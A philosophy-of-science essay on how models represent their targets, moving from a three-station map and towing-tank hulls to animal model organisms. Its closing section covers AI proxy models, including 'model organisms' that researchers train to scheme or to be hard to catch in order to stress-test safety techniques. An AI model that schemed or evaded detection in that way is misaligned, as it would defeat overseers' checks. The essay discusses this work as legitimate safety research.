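Researchers interpret what the network has learned in two steps. They first use an interpretability method to find which input features most affected the network's decision. They then need a key that connects those features with the disease. As with Schelling's model, Sullivan thinks that the key should lead to a weaker and more general claim. For example, the network classifies a certain mole as a melanoma largely because of differences in pigmentation, and the researcher concludes only that such differences may indicate melanoma. The interpretability method is itself an idealised model and may introduce its own errors.

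This comparison works better for some targets than for others. If the target is the diagnosis, the network differs from the puck model because its outputs are claims about particular moles, and many of them are true. If the target is the biology of melanoma, the researcher may not have a key. Sullivan acknowledges that the right key may be unknown, and suggests that a network's opacity may start to matter here. Without a key, a researcher can't validly infer anything about the biology from the network, true or false. On Contessa's definition, the network then doesn't represent the biology for that researcher, because the researcher lacks an interpretation, and greater similarity between the network and skin wouldn't supply one.

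Sullivan also says that people who still think representation requires similarity can ask whether a model's idealisations fail, instead of whether it represents. She leaves a full account of such failure for later work, but one test she suggests is to look for spurious correlations. For example, doctors might tend to place a ruler beside a mole when they suspect melanoma, and a network might learn to look for rulers. Its diagnoses might be right for most photographs from the same clinics. A researcher who concluded that the network had found a sign of melanoma in the skin would be wrong, and could discover this by cropping the rulers from the photographs and running the network again.

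## Whether every conclusion can be false: a formal check

Contessa's argument from the failed hypothesis assumes that a model can be wrong about everything in a real target. There is no clear historical example of such a model, but a map of three stations is enough to test whether one is possible.

Suppose a network has stations A, B and C. Direct trains run between A and C and between B and C, but not between A and B. A map of the network has three circles, marked A, B and C, and a single line joining A and B. On the usual reading, a line means that direct trains run between two stations, and a missing line means that they don't. A reader will therefore infer that direct trains run between A and B, but not between A and C or between B and C. All three conclusions are false, so the map seems to be wholly unfaithful.

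The example is new, as are the calculations below. The rules of inference are Contessa's, and several of the arguments that complicate the verdict come from published work: Elay Shech's objection to Contessa, David Miller's argument about the choice of basic terms, and a much older objection by the mathematician Max Newman.

### The stations exist

Contessa's Rule 1 allows a reader to infer from the circle marked A that station A is in the network, and likewise for B and C. All three conclusions are true. If they count, three of the six conclusions drawn from the map are true, so the map is partly faithful.

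The same reasoning applies to far more than this map:

1. An analytic interpretation picks out at least one relevant object in the vehicle and pairs it with an object in the target.
2. Rule 1 lets the user infer that the paired object is in the target.
3. If the object really is there, as the definition literally requires, the conclusion is true.

So no vehicle with an analytic interpretation is wholly unfaithful. Contessa doesn't draw this consequence, and it conflicts with his supposition that investigators might find every valid inference from a model to be unsound. The result doesn't cover other kinds of interpretation, which he considers conceivable but rare. It also shows that complete faithfulness can require very little. Contessa allows an interpretation to include no relations, so a sheet of paper with only the names of the three stations on it would be completely faithful to the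 network.

Shech (2015), in *Scientific misrepresentation and guides to ontology*, objects to the same part of the definition, arguing that Contessa's account leaves no room for misrepresentation. As Nguyen and Frigg explain the objection, the account seems to require that the relevant objects, properties and relations exist in the target. Suppose the mapmaker adds a circle, D, for a station that nobody built. The map is wrong about the network. But D corresponds to nothing in the network, so on this reading the user has no analytic interpretation that includes D, and the map doesn't misrepresent the network in that respect. Nguyen and Frigg don't connect the objection with Rule 1, but both problems arise because the definition assumes that the paired objects exist.

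Nguyen and Frigg think the objection depends on a very strict reading of Contessa. They add that José Díez solved the problem in 2020 with his "Ensemble-Plus-Standing-For" account, whose conditions rule out a mismatch in the number of objects. These conditions don't make it any easier to find a wholly unfaithful map. The map of A, B and C has three circles, and if the number of circles must match the number of stations, a reader can correctly infer that there are three stations.

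On a looser reading of Contessa, the user only has to suppose that the paired objects exist. The circle marked D then leads to a false conclusion by Rule 1, as it should. But some true conclusions remain even if every station on a map is imaginary. Contessa lets readers infer from a missing name that the network has no such station, as with Louvre Rivoli. Any map omits infinitely many possible names, nearly all of which the network also lacks. If a map of London showed only imaginary stations, and none was called Zanzibar Parade, readers could still correctly conclude that London has no station by that name.

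A map can therefore be wholly unfaithful only if conclusions about which stations exist don't count. One reason to exclude them is that the mapmaker had to know about station A before using a circle to denote it, and so can't learn from the circle that A exists, although a visitor who has never heard of A can. But for some scientific models, the existence of the parts is the main thing in dispute. Shech identifies faithful representations as those that act as guides to ontology (what exists), which makes claims of existence central to faithfulness.

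### What follows from a false claim

Suppose only conclusions about links count. The map still yields truths if a reader may also draw weaker conclusions from the false ones. The false conclusion that A and B have a direct link implies that at least one pair of stations has a direct link, which is true. More generally, for any false claim *p* and any true claim *q*, "*p* or *q*" follows from *p* and is true. So if a map's content includes everything that follows logically from it, every map with any content is partly faithful.

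Some of these weaker conclusions are useful. For example, an engineer may want to know how many direct links each station has. The map shows one each for A and B and none for C. In the real network, A and B have one each and C has two. So the map gives the right number of links for A and B, although it shows the wrong link in both cases.

It isn't obvious whether Contessa would count such conclusions. Under his 2007 definition, an inference is valid only if it accords with one of three rules, none of which produces a claim of the form "*p* or *q*". But his informal description in *Models and Maps* says more loosely that an inference is valid only if it accords with a systematic set of rules, and such a set could include a rule for weakening or combining conclusions.

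Karl Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, or "truthlikeness", failed because of a similar difficulty. Popper proposed in 1963 that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without having fewer true ones. "More" means that one theory has all the other's true consequences and some besides. In 1974 Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

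For example, a map that joins all three pairs of stations is wrong only about A and B, so it seems closer to the truth than the original map. But a reader of the original map can correctly conclude that A has exactly one direct link, whereas a reader of the triangular map will conclude that it has two. The triangular map therefore doesn't yield every truth that the original does. Under Contessa's own test, too, one representation is strictly more faithful than another only if it yields every truth that the other does. If all logical consequences count, the triangular map fails this test, and it could rank higher only if we compared how far each map's false conclusions are from the truth.

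One remedy is to be stricter about what counts as part of a claim. Stephen Yablo calls a claim partly true if some part of it is wholly true, but he doesn't treat every consequence of a claim as one of its parts. "A and B have a direct link" entails "A and B have a direct link, or A and C do", but the second claim isn't part of the first, because it brings in a new subject, the trains between A and C. Nguyen and Frigg report that Arnon Levy has applied Yablo's notion to scientific models. Levy proposes that users take what they are supposed to imagine when using a model as partly true of the target, though he admits that this doesn't suit idealisations that distort the target.

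### Which terms are basic?

Even if we forbid weaker conclusions, the number of errors still depends on the terms in which people state the conclusions. In Miller's example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather has one error, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather has three. Miller then calls weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan", which has three errors, and the second becomes "cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan", which has one.

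The same change of terms works for the stations. Instead of asking whether A–C and B–C have direct links, someone could ask whether each pair matches A–B, where two pairs match if both have a direct link or neither does.

| Question | Real network | Original map | Triangular map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A and B have a direct link? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do A and C? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do B and C? | Yes | No | Yes |
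| Is A–C like A–B? | No | No | Yes |
| Is B–C like A–B? | No | No | Yes |

The answers to the first three questions determine the answers to the last two. The answers to the A–B question and the last two also determine the rest, so the two vocabularies give exactly the same information. In the vocabulary of links, the original map is wrong on all three questions and the triangular map is right on two. In the other vocabulary, the original map is right on two of the three questions and the triangular map is right on none.

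By Miller's argument, logic gives no reason to prefer "has a direct link" to "is like A–B", even though the first seems simple and the second contrived. Someone who started with "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" could define "rainy" and "windy" from them, and would find "rainy" and "windy" just as contrived. Contessa's definition gives no reason either, because it lets the user choose the relevant relations. A user could choose a relation among four places, "*x* and *y* are like *z* and *w*", and by Rule 2 would draw two true conclusions from the original map.

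Changing the terms doesn't make any false claim true. Passengers at A who trust the original map still won't look for the train to C. They also have a good reason to prefer the ordinary terms, since they want to know where they can go, and learning that A–C is unlike A–B doesn't help them unless they also know about A–B. But this reason depends on what passengers want, so the verdict that the map is wholly unfaithful does too.

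### Reading a line as "no line"

Suppose instead that a reader takes a line to mean no direct link, and a missing line to mean a direct link. This is also a legitimate analytic interpretation, because the reader pairs "no line joins *x* and *y*" on the map with "*x* and *y* have a direct link" in the network. Every conclusion about links is then true, just as the reversed diagram of the hens gave six right answers under a reversed key. The same map is therefore completely faithful about links under this interpretation, although it was wholly unfaithful about them under the previous one.

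What a map gets right depends on how it is read as well as on what is printed on it. Contessa notes that people can always devise non-standard rules for reading a map, and that an inference valid under one set of rules may not be valid under another. In his positive proposal, Shech makes the related point that an epistemic representation has a "representational code" in addition to a reference and contents.

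Faithfulness is therefore different from the amount of information a map carries. Imagine a workshop that makes many maps of networks in which half the pairs of stations have a direct link. Whether or not a pair has a link, the workshop's maps are right about it with probability *p*. By Claude Shannon's standard measure, the information that a map carries about each pair, in bits, is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

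The result is 1 bit if the workshop is always right (*p* = 1) or always wrong (*p* = 0), about 0.19 bits if *p* is 0.75, and zero if *p* is 0.5. A workshop that always prints lines in the wrong places is therefore as informative as a perfect one, and far more informative than one that is right three times out of four. But only a reader who knows about the fault can use this information, so an ordinary passenger would be better off with the workshop that is usually right.

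The trick also depends on each question having only two possible answers. If a passenger asks which of ten equally likely stations comes next and the map always gives a wrong answer, with errors spread evenly, the passenger can rule out just one station. The map carries about 0.15 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits for a map that is always right. Even an expert may therefore learn very little from a model that is reliably wrong about quantities or anything else with many possible values.

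### How rare is total error?

With three pairs of stations there are eight possible maps, because each pair either has a line or doesn't. Only the original map is wrong about every pair. If the mapmaker had tossed a coin for each pair, the chance of drawing that map would have been 1 in 8.

If a map has *n* independent yes-or-no features and each is right half the time, the chance that all are wrong is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten features and 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty. A network of only seven stations already has 21 pairs, so almost every map of it drawn by tossing coins would be right about at least one pair. Requiring at least one true conclusion therefore excludes almost nothing. A defender of partial faithfulness presumably wants to separate models from arbitrary marks on paper, and this requirement doesn't do that.

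The calculation assumes that each guess has an even chance of being right and that the errors are independent. Both assumptions often fail for scientific models. If the features are quantities and each guess has only a one-in-ten chance of being close enough, all twenty guesses will be wrong about 12 per cent of the time. Errors can also be linked. Suppose a mapmaker tosses one coin to decide whether to copy a survey correctly or reverse every entry. Each feature still has an even chance of being right, but half the time every feature is wrong. In science, a single mistaken assumption can likewise produce many false conclusions, as Thomson's assumption about positive charge did, so total error needn't be as rare among models that depend on one idea as it is among random maps.

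### Newman's objection

Requiring the map and the network to share a structure can be an even weaker demand. This follows from Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. In mathematics, a relation is just a set of pairs. Any three objects A, B and C have a set that contains only the pair A–B, so three stations have one whether or not any trains run between them. The original map therefore matches *some* relation among the stations perfectly, as does each of the other seven maps, so such a match shows only that there are enough stations.

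To avoid this result, one has to restrict the relations that count. If the relation must be "has a direct link", the original map no longer matches the network. But the restriction can't be purely structural. It has to mention trains, or something else people can identify apart from the pattern. Nguyen and Frigg count a version of the objection among the problems for structural accounts of representation.

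Requiring only shared structure therefore allows all eight maps, and requiring at least one true answer about links allows seven, some of which are very poor.

### Stronger requirements

Two stronger requirements avoid these difficulties. The first, truth in the respects that matter, requires a model to yield true answers, or answers close enough to the truth, to the questions its user needs it to answer. The user must choose the questions and the rules for reading the model before seeing which answers are right. This removes the trivial truths about Zanzibar Parade and settles which terms are basic and which weaker conclusions count. The original map fails for a passenger who wants to go from A to C, but it succeeds for the engineer who only wants to know how many links A has.

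The second is accuracy better than chance. Over a sufficiently large set of questions, a model must give more right answers than its user could expect without it. This is hard to apply because a coin toss is often the wrong baseline. Suppose seven stations lie along a single line and only neighbouring stations have a direct link. Only 6 of the 21 pairs are then linked, so a sheet with the seven names and no lines gets 15 pairs right, or 71 per cent. A map that gets 14 pairs right beats the coin, which would get 10 or 11 right on average, but does worse than the blank sheet. A map that gets 18 right makes three errors, half as many as the blank sheet.

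For maps with twenty yes-or-no features, each of which a coin decides, the requirements compare as follows.

| Requirement | Share of random maps that meet it |
|---|---|
| Some relation in the network matches the map | All |
| At least one feature is right | All but 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Five features, chosen beforehand, are all right | 1 in 32 |
| At least 15 features are right | About 1 in 48 |
| All twenty features are right | 1 in 1,048,576 |

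Small models can meet even the stronger requirements by luck. A random map of the three stations is right about every link 1 time in 8, so a perfect score on three questions is weak evidence that the mapmaker knew anything about the network. A random map would very rarely get all of twenty questions wrong, so a map that does is probably connected with the network in some systematic way, and its user should check whether the symbols in its key have been swapped.

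Someone who favours what Poznic calls a "thick" account, which starts from what makes a representation adequate, could build either requirement into the definition of representation. Unlike "at least one true conclusion", either would make a real difference to the definition. But both would have the same drawback as a similarity threshold, because a map that fell just short would not count as a map of the network at all, even a bad one. And the original map would represent the three stations for the engineer but not for the passenger, who is wrong about those same stations because of it. The requirements make more sense as conditions on accuracy. Researchers can also use them to decide when to rely on a model, by checking its past conclusions against them, provided somebody recorded the questions and the key in advance.

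## Physical stand-ins compared with their targets

The map of three stations was wrong about every link until its reader took a line between two stations to mean that no direct trains run between them. Although nobody reads Underground maps that way, engineers who test scale models routinely do something similar, because the speeds and forces they measure on a model are far from the ones they want to know. Since the model and its target both exist, people can compare them to find out which reading of the model works.

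### A hull in a towing tank

Nguyen and Frigg's shipbuilder has to find the resistance a liner will meet at a given speed. They give no figures for the test, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the liner is 200 metres long and must sail at 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots. The shipbuilder makes a 2-metre model, at a scale of 1 to 100. Towing tanks mostly use larger models, but this scale keeps the arithmetic simple.

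The shipbuilder must first decide how fast to tow the model. A ship pushes up waves that travel along with it, and in deep water a wave travelling at speed *V* has a length of 2π*V*²/*g*. At 10 metres per second the liner's waves are 64 metres long, so about three fit along its side. Towed at that speed, the model would also make 64-metre waves, 32 times the length of its hull. At 1 metre per second the model's waves are 64 centimetres long, and again about three fit along its side. The model and the liner then have the same Froude number, *V*/√(*gL*), where *L* is the length of the hull and the value is about 0.23 for both. The number is named after William Froude, the Victorian engineer who worked out this way of testing ships.

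Wave resistance equals ½ρ*SV*²*C*, where ρ is the density of the water, *S* is the area of hull under water, *V* is the speed, and *C* is a coefficient that depends on the hull's shape and its Froude number. The model and the liner have the same shape and Froude number, so they have the same *C*. The liner's underwater area is 100², or 10,000, times the model's, and its speed squared is 100 times the model's. Its wave resistance is therefore a million times the model's.

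Friction doesn't follow this rule, because its coefficient depends on the Reynolds number, *VL*/ν, where ν is the water's viscosity divided by its density. In the same water, the Reynolds number is 2 million for the model and 2 billion for the liner. To make them equal, the shipbuilder would have to tow the model at 1,000 metres per second or find a liquid whose ν is a thousandth of water's. Towing at that speed would mean the Froude numbers no longer matched.

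The shipbuilder therefore calculates friction separately. A standard formula, which the International Towing Tank Conference adopted in 1957, puts the friction coefficient at 0.075/(log₁₀*Re* − 2)², where *Re* is the Reynolds number. That comes to 0.00405 for the model and 0.00141 for the liner. Suppose the liner has 6,000 square metres of hull under water and the model has 0.6, and that the total resistance measured in the tank is 1.5 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple. The calculation then goes as follows:

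1. Friction on the model is ½ × 1,000 × 0.6 × 1² × 0.00405, or about 1.22 newtons.
2. The remaining 0.28 newtons come mainly from waves. Multiplied by a million, they give 280,000 newtons for the liner.
3. Friction on the liner is ½ × 1,000 × 6,000 × 10² × 0.00141, or about 420,000 newtons.
4. The liner's total resistance is therefore about 700,000 newtons.

Other ways of reading the same measurement give very different results.

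| How the shipbuilder reads the 1.5 newtons | Liner's resistance at 10 m/s | Power needed to overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | 1.5 newtons | 15 watts |
| All of it times a million | 1.5 million newtons | 15 megawatts |
| Waves times a million, friction calculated separately | About 700,000 newtons | About 7 megawatts |

On the first reading, an ocean liner would need only as much power as a light bulb. The figure is also wrong for the liner at the model's speed of 1 metre per second, because friction alone would exceed 5,000 newtons. The second reading would lead the shipbuilder to install an engine about twice as powerful as necessary.

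All three readings follow systematic rules, so each supports valid inferences about the liner, but their conclusions can't all be true. As with the map of three stations, a vehicle is faithful or unfaithful only in combination with its key. The speeds and forces have to be converted, though some features, such as the ratio of the hull's length to its breadth, do not.

The third reading has held up in trials at sea. In the early 1870s Froude had one warship tow another, HMS *Greyhound*, measured the pull, and compared it with his prediction from a model. The two agreed well, though the ship's resistance was somewhat higher, which Froude attributed to its rough copper bottom. He made that correction after seeing the result, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. Tank engineers now add an allowance based on earlier ships, which they can set before a new ship is launched, so each new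 ship provides a fair test of the key.

### What the key relies on

The key gives true answers only because the model and the liner are alike in certain ways. Nguyen and Frigg mention the most obvious one, that the model's shape has to reflect the ship's. But shape isn't enough. Suppose the shipbuilder makes a perfect 10-centimetre copy of the liner. To match the liner's Froude number, it has to move at 22 centimetres per second. Because of surface tension, waves on water can't travel more slowly than about 23 centimetres per second, so the copy would make almost no waves, and the shipbuilder would wrongly conclude that the liner makes almost none either.

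Engineers also deliberately make models look less like the ship. They often fix a row of small studs near the model's bow, although the ship has none. Water can flow smoothly over part of a small hull where it would be turbulent along a ship, and the studs make it turbulent, so the flow around the model is more like the flow around the ship. This is the likeness that matters, and defining it requires a theory of fluids.

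This supports Poznic and Chakravartty's "miracle" argument, but only for successful inference. The shipbuilder could also tow Nguyen and Frigg's barrel and apply the same key. This would still give a figure for the liner's resistance, but the figure would be inaccurate.

A key doesn't make up for a lack of likeness just by supplying the right answer. The rule "whatever the instrument shows, write 700,000 newtons" gives the right answer for this liner, and would do so with the barrel as well, but the vehicle contributes nothing to that answer. The shipbuilder could expose the rule by giving the model a blunter bow. The fake key's prediction would stay the same, whereas the proper key's would change roughly as the liner's resistance would if its bow were blunter.

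The likeness can also be much more abstract. In *Representing with model organisms*, Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025) discuss the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a hydraulic computer from the 1950s in which water stands for money and reservoirs stand for sectors of an economy. Users need a key to convert the water's circulation time into a period for the British economy. They argue that the machine relies on some similarity between the flow of water and the flow of money, but that the machine as a whole needn't resemble Britain's economy at all.

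### What makes a mouse a model of human disease?

Biologists have used mice and rats to study human disease for more than a century, though they have no equivalent of the Froude number for mice. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health put the mouse and the rat on an official list of "model organisms", along with the fruit fly, the zebrafish and a few others. Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli have given an influential account of what these organisms have in common, most fully in *Model Organisms* (2020).

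One account of model organisms uses two notions, representational target and representational scope. The target is the set of phenomena that researchers use the organism to study, such as tumour growth. The scope is the range of other organisms to which they extend the results. On this account, a mouse is a model of a human cancer if that cancer, or some process involved in it, is part of its target and human beings are within its scope.

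According to Ankeny and Leonelli, an organism becomes and remains a model organism through a "repertoire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that a repertoire includes the organism's own features, such as a short life cycle, as well as shared databases, centres that supply standard strains, long-term funding, and a commitment to the idea that evolution has conserved many processes across species. Biologists have studied axolotls widely, but Ankeny and Leonelli don't count them as model organisms, because axolotls lack parts of such a repertoire.

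None of this requires researchers' conclusions about people to be true. Ankeny and Leonelli define scope as the extent to which researchers "see their findings as applicable" to other organisms, and researchers can be mistaken about that. Bolker, reviewing *Model Organisms*, infers that a species becomes a model only after a scientific community has decided it is a reliable tool for certain purposes. If so, biologists who call the mouse a model organism are expressing some trust in it as well as saying what it stands for. That trust may be misplaced, so the mouse still doesn't have to be accurate to count as a model.

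Some animals can help researchers learn about people without resembling them. Doctors used to test for pregnancy by injecting a woman's urine into a frog, *Xenopus*, which laid eggs if the urine contained pregnancy hormones. Under the key, "the frog has laid eggs" translates to "the woman is pregnant". Like litmus paper, the test relied on a causal connection, in this case between the woman's hormones and the frog's egg-laying. It depended hardly at all on a likeness between the reproductive systems of women and frogs.

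Researchers also study some animals because those animals differ from us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "negative models" and gives the example of chimpanzees, which don't become ill from HIV in the way people do. This resistance doesn't carry over to people, but researchers hope that finding what protects chimpanzees will explain what goes wrong in patients or suggest a treatment.

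### Keys for animal experiments

Ankeny and Leonelli accept Nguyen and Frigg's DEKI account, but they identify the key with the whole repertoire. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, objects that a repertoire of funding arrangements, databases and background theory isn't a rule for translating features of a mouse into features of a person. He calls the repertoire a "broad" key, and calls the specific rule that connects one feature of the animal with one feature of the target a "local" key. Researchers need a local key first, because without one it isn't clear what they are claiming about people. They can then use the repertoire to argue that the claim is true.

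Sartori gives the conversion of drug doses as one example of a local key. Suppose 0.2 milligrams of a drug cures a 20-gram mouse, and a doctor wants to know what dose to try in a 60-kilogram person. The doctor could interpret the mouse result in at least three ways.

| Key | Dose for the person |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 0.2 milligrams |
| The same amount per kilogram | 600 milligrams |
| The amount per kilogram divided by about 12 | About 50 milligrams |

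The third key is the US Food and Drug Administration's usual conversion from mice, which accounts for small animals having more surface area for their weight. Researchers then reduce the result for safety before giving the drug to people. As with the liner, a single measurement supports several incompatible claims. But no key for doses is as well established as the one for hulls. The right conversion varies from drug to drug, depending on how each species absorbs it and breaks it down.

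Other keys pair parts of two organisms that do the same job. Sartori's example is chromosome folding, which researchers have studied in fruit flies. In vertebrates, the protein CTCF does the most to mark out the folded regions. The fly's version is present at only 28 per cent of the borders between such regions, and other proteins are probably more important in flies. Someone who assumed that the proteins that matter in flies also matter in people would be wrong about which ones matter. Sartori's "functional identity key" instead pairs the set of proteins that shapes the fly's chromosomes with the set that shapes ours.

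Biologists often leave the key unstated. Sartori describes a study of how anaesthetics impair the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*. The researchers take their results to be relevant to people but give little detail about how a worm's behaviour translates into a person's. Rorot (2025), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, calls the incomplete mappings that researchers use while developing a new model organism "key-sketches". A sketch may be good enough to suggest the next experiment, but it makes failure harder to interpret. If a drug cures mice but not patients, the mouse's disease may have been too different from the patients', or the researchers may have chosen the wrong dose. Shipbuilders can separate the corresponding errors because they know which part of the key deals with friction.

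### Is the mouse itself the model?

Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda argue that a mouse is, strictly speaking, a "carrier", the material object from which researchers build a model, and not itself a model. The model consists of a selected part of the mouse, such as the cellular processes by which a tumour grows, together with an interpretation of that part as a mechanism. Researchers can use the model to represent a similar process in people. On this view, neither the whole mouse nor the whole patient is part of the representation. They compare the mouse to a territory. Biologists map only certain parts of it, then use the maps to find their way around other territories.

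Sartori argued that the whole animal, or a whole laboratory population, represents the target, because researchers can't in practice separate the features they care about from the rest of the organism. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda agree that the features are physically inseparable, but deny that all of them are therefore part of the model. The Phillips–Newlyn machine needs its pump to work, but the pump doesn't represent anything in the economy.

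The answer makes little difference to how faithful the model is. Both sides agree that only selected features lead to claims about the patient, so neither would count the mouse's tail as an error. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda's point about similarity matters more. They note that DEKI doesn't require a model to be similar to its target, but they think similarity is important in work with model organisms, where researchers *presume* that the process in the animal resembles the one in people. That presumption can be false, so their view is compatible with a model that gets everything wrong.

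But they also propose a principle of "modeling proportionality", on which the selected part of the carrier is proportional to the target, meaning roughly that it contains neither too little relevant detail nor too much irrelevant detail. If they mean this as a condition on representing, then representation again requires actual likeness, and a mouse experiment that left out most of what drives a human disease would not represent the disease at all, even inaccurately. Proportionality is more plausibly something researchers aim for when they build a model.

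Levy and Currie (2015), in *Model Organisms Are Not (Theoretical) Models*, deny for a different reason that model organisms are models in the same sense as the Lotka–Volterra equations. They think biologists treat an animal as a specimen of a wider class and extrapolate from it, often because its species shares ancestors with the target species. Sartori answers that specimens are also about something, since geneticists who study a fly to form hypotheses about other species get results about those species, and often need a key to work out what the results imply for them. Sartori also points out that Levy and Currie said they were discussing how scientists justify inferences, not how models represent. Shared ancestry can therefore explain why biologists trust an animal, even if Sartori is right that the animal represents.

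### How often do animal results carry over to people?

Parkkinen and Williamson (2020), in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, compare four ways of arguing that a result will carry over from a model organism to its target: generalising from the species tested so far, tracing a mechanism step by step in both species, reasoning from shared ancestry, and looking for agreement among independent lines of evidence. They argue that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. Statins, one of their cases, show why a single species can be a poor guide. In the 1970s the biochemist Akira Endo and his colleagues found that compactin, the first statin, didn't lower cholesterol in rats. It did lower cholesterol in hens and dogs, and later in patients.

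A single case can't show how often such errors happen. In 2024 Ineichen and colleagues addressed the question in *PLOS Biology* with a large umbrella review, which is a review of existing reviews. They searched three medical databases up to August 2023 and included 122 articles, covering 54 human diseases and 367 treatments. About a third of the articles dealt with neurological diseases. For each treatment tested in animals, they examined how far it had progressed.

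| Stage | Share of treatments that reached it | Median time from animal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Any study in people | 50 per cent | 5 years |
| A randomised controlled trial | 40 per cent | 7 years |
| Approval by a regulator | 5 per cent | 10 years |

Where both kinds of study existed, they also found 86 per cent agreement between positive results in animals and positive results in people.

The figures of 5 and 86 per cent measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Five per cent of 367 treatments is about 18, but the animal experiments were not necessarily wrong about the others. A treatment may still be in trials, since approval typically takes ten years. Its developer may have run out of money, or a rival treatment may have turned out to be better. An experiment that shrinks tumours in mice supports a claim about tumours in people, and perhaps about the survival of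 patients, but not about what a regulator will decide.

The 86 per cent is closer to a measure of faithfulness, but it probably overstates how well animal results predict human ones. It covers only treatments that somebody thought promising enough to test in people. It also leaves out negative results, such as the rats' response to compactin, and researchers often drop a treatment that fails in animals, so nobody learns whether it would have helped patients. Journals' preference for positive results can inflate agreement too. If 86 per cent of published early trials reported a benefit whatever happened in the animals, then 86 per cent of positive animal results would be followed by a positive result in people, even though the animal results predicted nothing. As with the map of seven stations, the score means little without a baseline, which here is the success rate of treatments that researchers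 chose without animal tests.

The mouse also has no single rate of success. In *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms* (2026), Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda argue that scope belongs to each model researchers build from an animal, not to the animal itself. Researchers have used adult mice to study metabolic disease, immune defences, behaviour and cancer, and some of these models may apply to all mammals while others apply only to mice and their close relatives. An average over 54 diseases is therefore a poor guide to whether a mouse experiment on one of them can be trusted. In *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* (2025), Kaplan gives a reason for particular caution in that field. Neuroscientists often adopt an animal because it has served well elsewhere and methods for studying it already exist. He concludes that many of their studies provide a weak basis for extrapolation.

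When results from animals carry over poorly to patients, researchers can change the animal as well as the key. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes efforts to "humanise" mice by giving them human cells or tissues, and to re-expose laboratory mice to microbes, because mice raised in very clean, uniform conditions can be less representative of patients. Like the studs on a model hull, these changes target the behaviour that matters for the prediction. Researchers can find out whether the changes work only by comparing the results with patients.

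These rates matter when deciding whether to rely on animal experiments. A hospital considering a trial has to weigh the chance that the treatment will work against the risk to patients, and a good record in similar cases is a reason to go ahead. But the rates can't show what makes a mouse represent a patient. To calculate them, Ineichen and colleagues had to decide which animal experiments were about which human diseases before they knew how the treatments turned out. If a mouse experiment stopped being about patients whenever its conclusion was false, they would have had to leave out every failure, and only successes would have remained.

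## Small and specially trained AI models in place of frontier systems

Once a drug tested in mice has been tried in patients, researchers can compare the results. People who use one AI model to learn about another often can't make a similar comparison, because companies keep many details of their most capable ("frontier") systems private. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and the amount of computation used to train it.

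Experiments on large models are also expensive. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) consider the case where training data increases in step with the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Computation then grows with the square of the model's size, and they calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Some of the systems that most worry safety researchers also don't exist yet. For these reasons, researchers study proxy models, which are smaller, easier to get hold of or specially trained.

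### Which model stands for which?

AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from biology and mostly use it for models they train to have a property they want to study. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) sorts these by purpose. "Worst-case" organisms make a problem as hard as possible in order to stress-test a safety technique. "Natural" organisms come from a realistic training process with some plausible change, and show how a failure could arise. Researchers train "constructed" organisms directly to have the property, for instance by giving a model a goal and training it to scheme, even though no company would train a model that way.

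In the comments on the post, one reader asks how worst-case organisms differ from constructed ones, since researchers train directly for the property in both cases. The reply is that a worst-case organism must be difficult to deal with, even if it is unrealistic, whereas a constructed one only has to behave like the real thing. Another commenter would call constructed organisms "trait models" and add a category called "ablations", which are models that have missed a step of their normal training. Ablations resemble mice with a disabled gene, and trait models resemble mice bred to develop a disease. Ward would count ablations as natural organisms. Researchers also study ordinary, unaltered models, which are closest to what biologists mean by a model organism.

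| Proxy | Vehicle | Target | Typical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | A model trained in the usual way with little computation | A much larger model trained in the same way | The large model will reach a certain level of performance |
| Ordinary open model | A model that anyone can download and inspect | Other models with similar training | A mechanism in this model probably exists in the others |
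| Ablation | A model that missed one training step | Models that went through the step | The step normally produces whatever this model lacks |
| Natural organism | A model from a realistic but altered training process | Models that companies might train in that way | Those models could fail in the same way |
| Trait model | A model that researchers trained to have a trait | A future model that acquires the trait without anyone intending it | The future model would behave like this one |
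| Worst-case organism | A model that researchers made as hard to catch as they could | A real model with the same hidden problem | A technique that works here will work there |

The last inference requires the real model to be no harder to catch than the model organism, but the two needn't be alike. One commenter doubts that anyone can count on this, and says that model organisms can show that a failure exists but never prove that one doesn't. The reply is that researchers should have good reason to believe the organism is harder to catch before they draw the inference.

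### Predicting a large model's loss

The best-tested inferences from small models to large ones concern "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In 2023 OpenAI described how it had fitted a formula to the losses of models smaller than GPT-4:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

Here *L* is the final loss, *C* is the amount of computation, *b* is negative, and *c* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. Each of the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate. So OpenAI checked this inference against the production model itself, although only OpenAI could do so.

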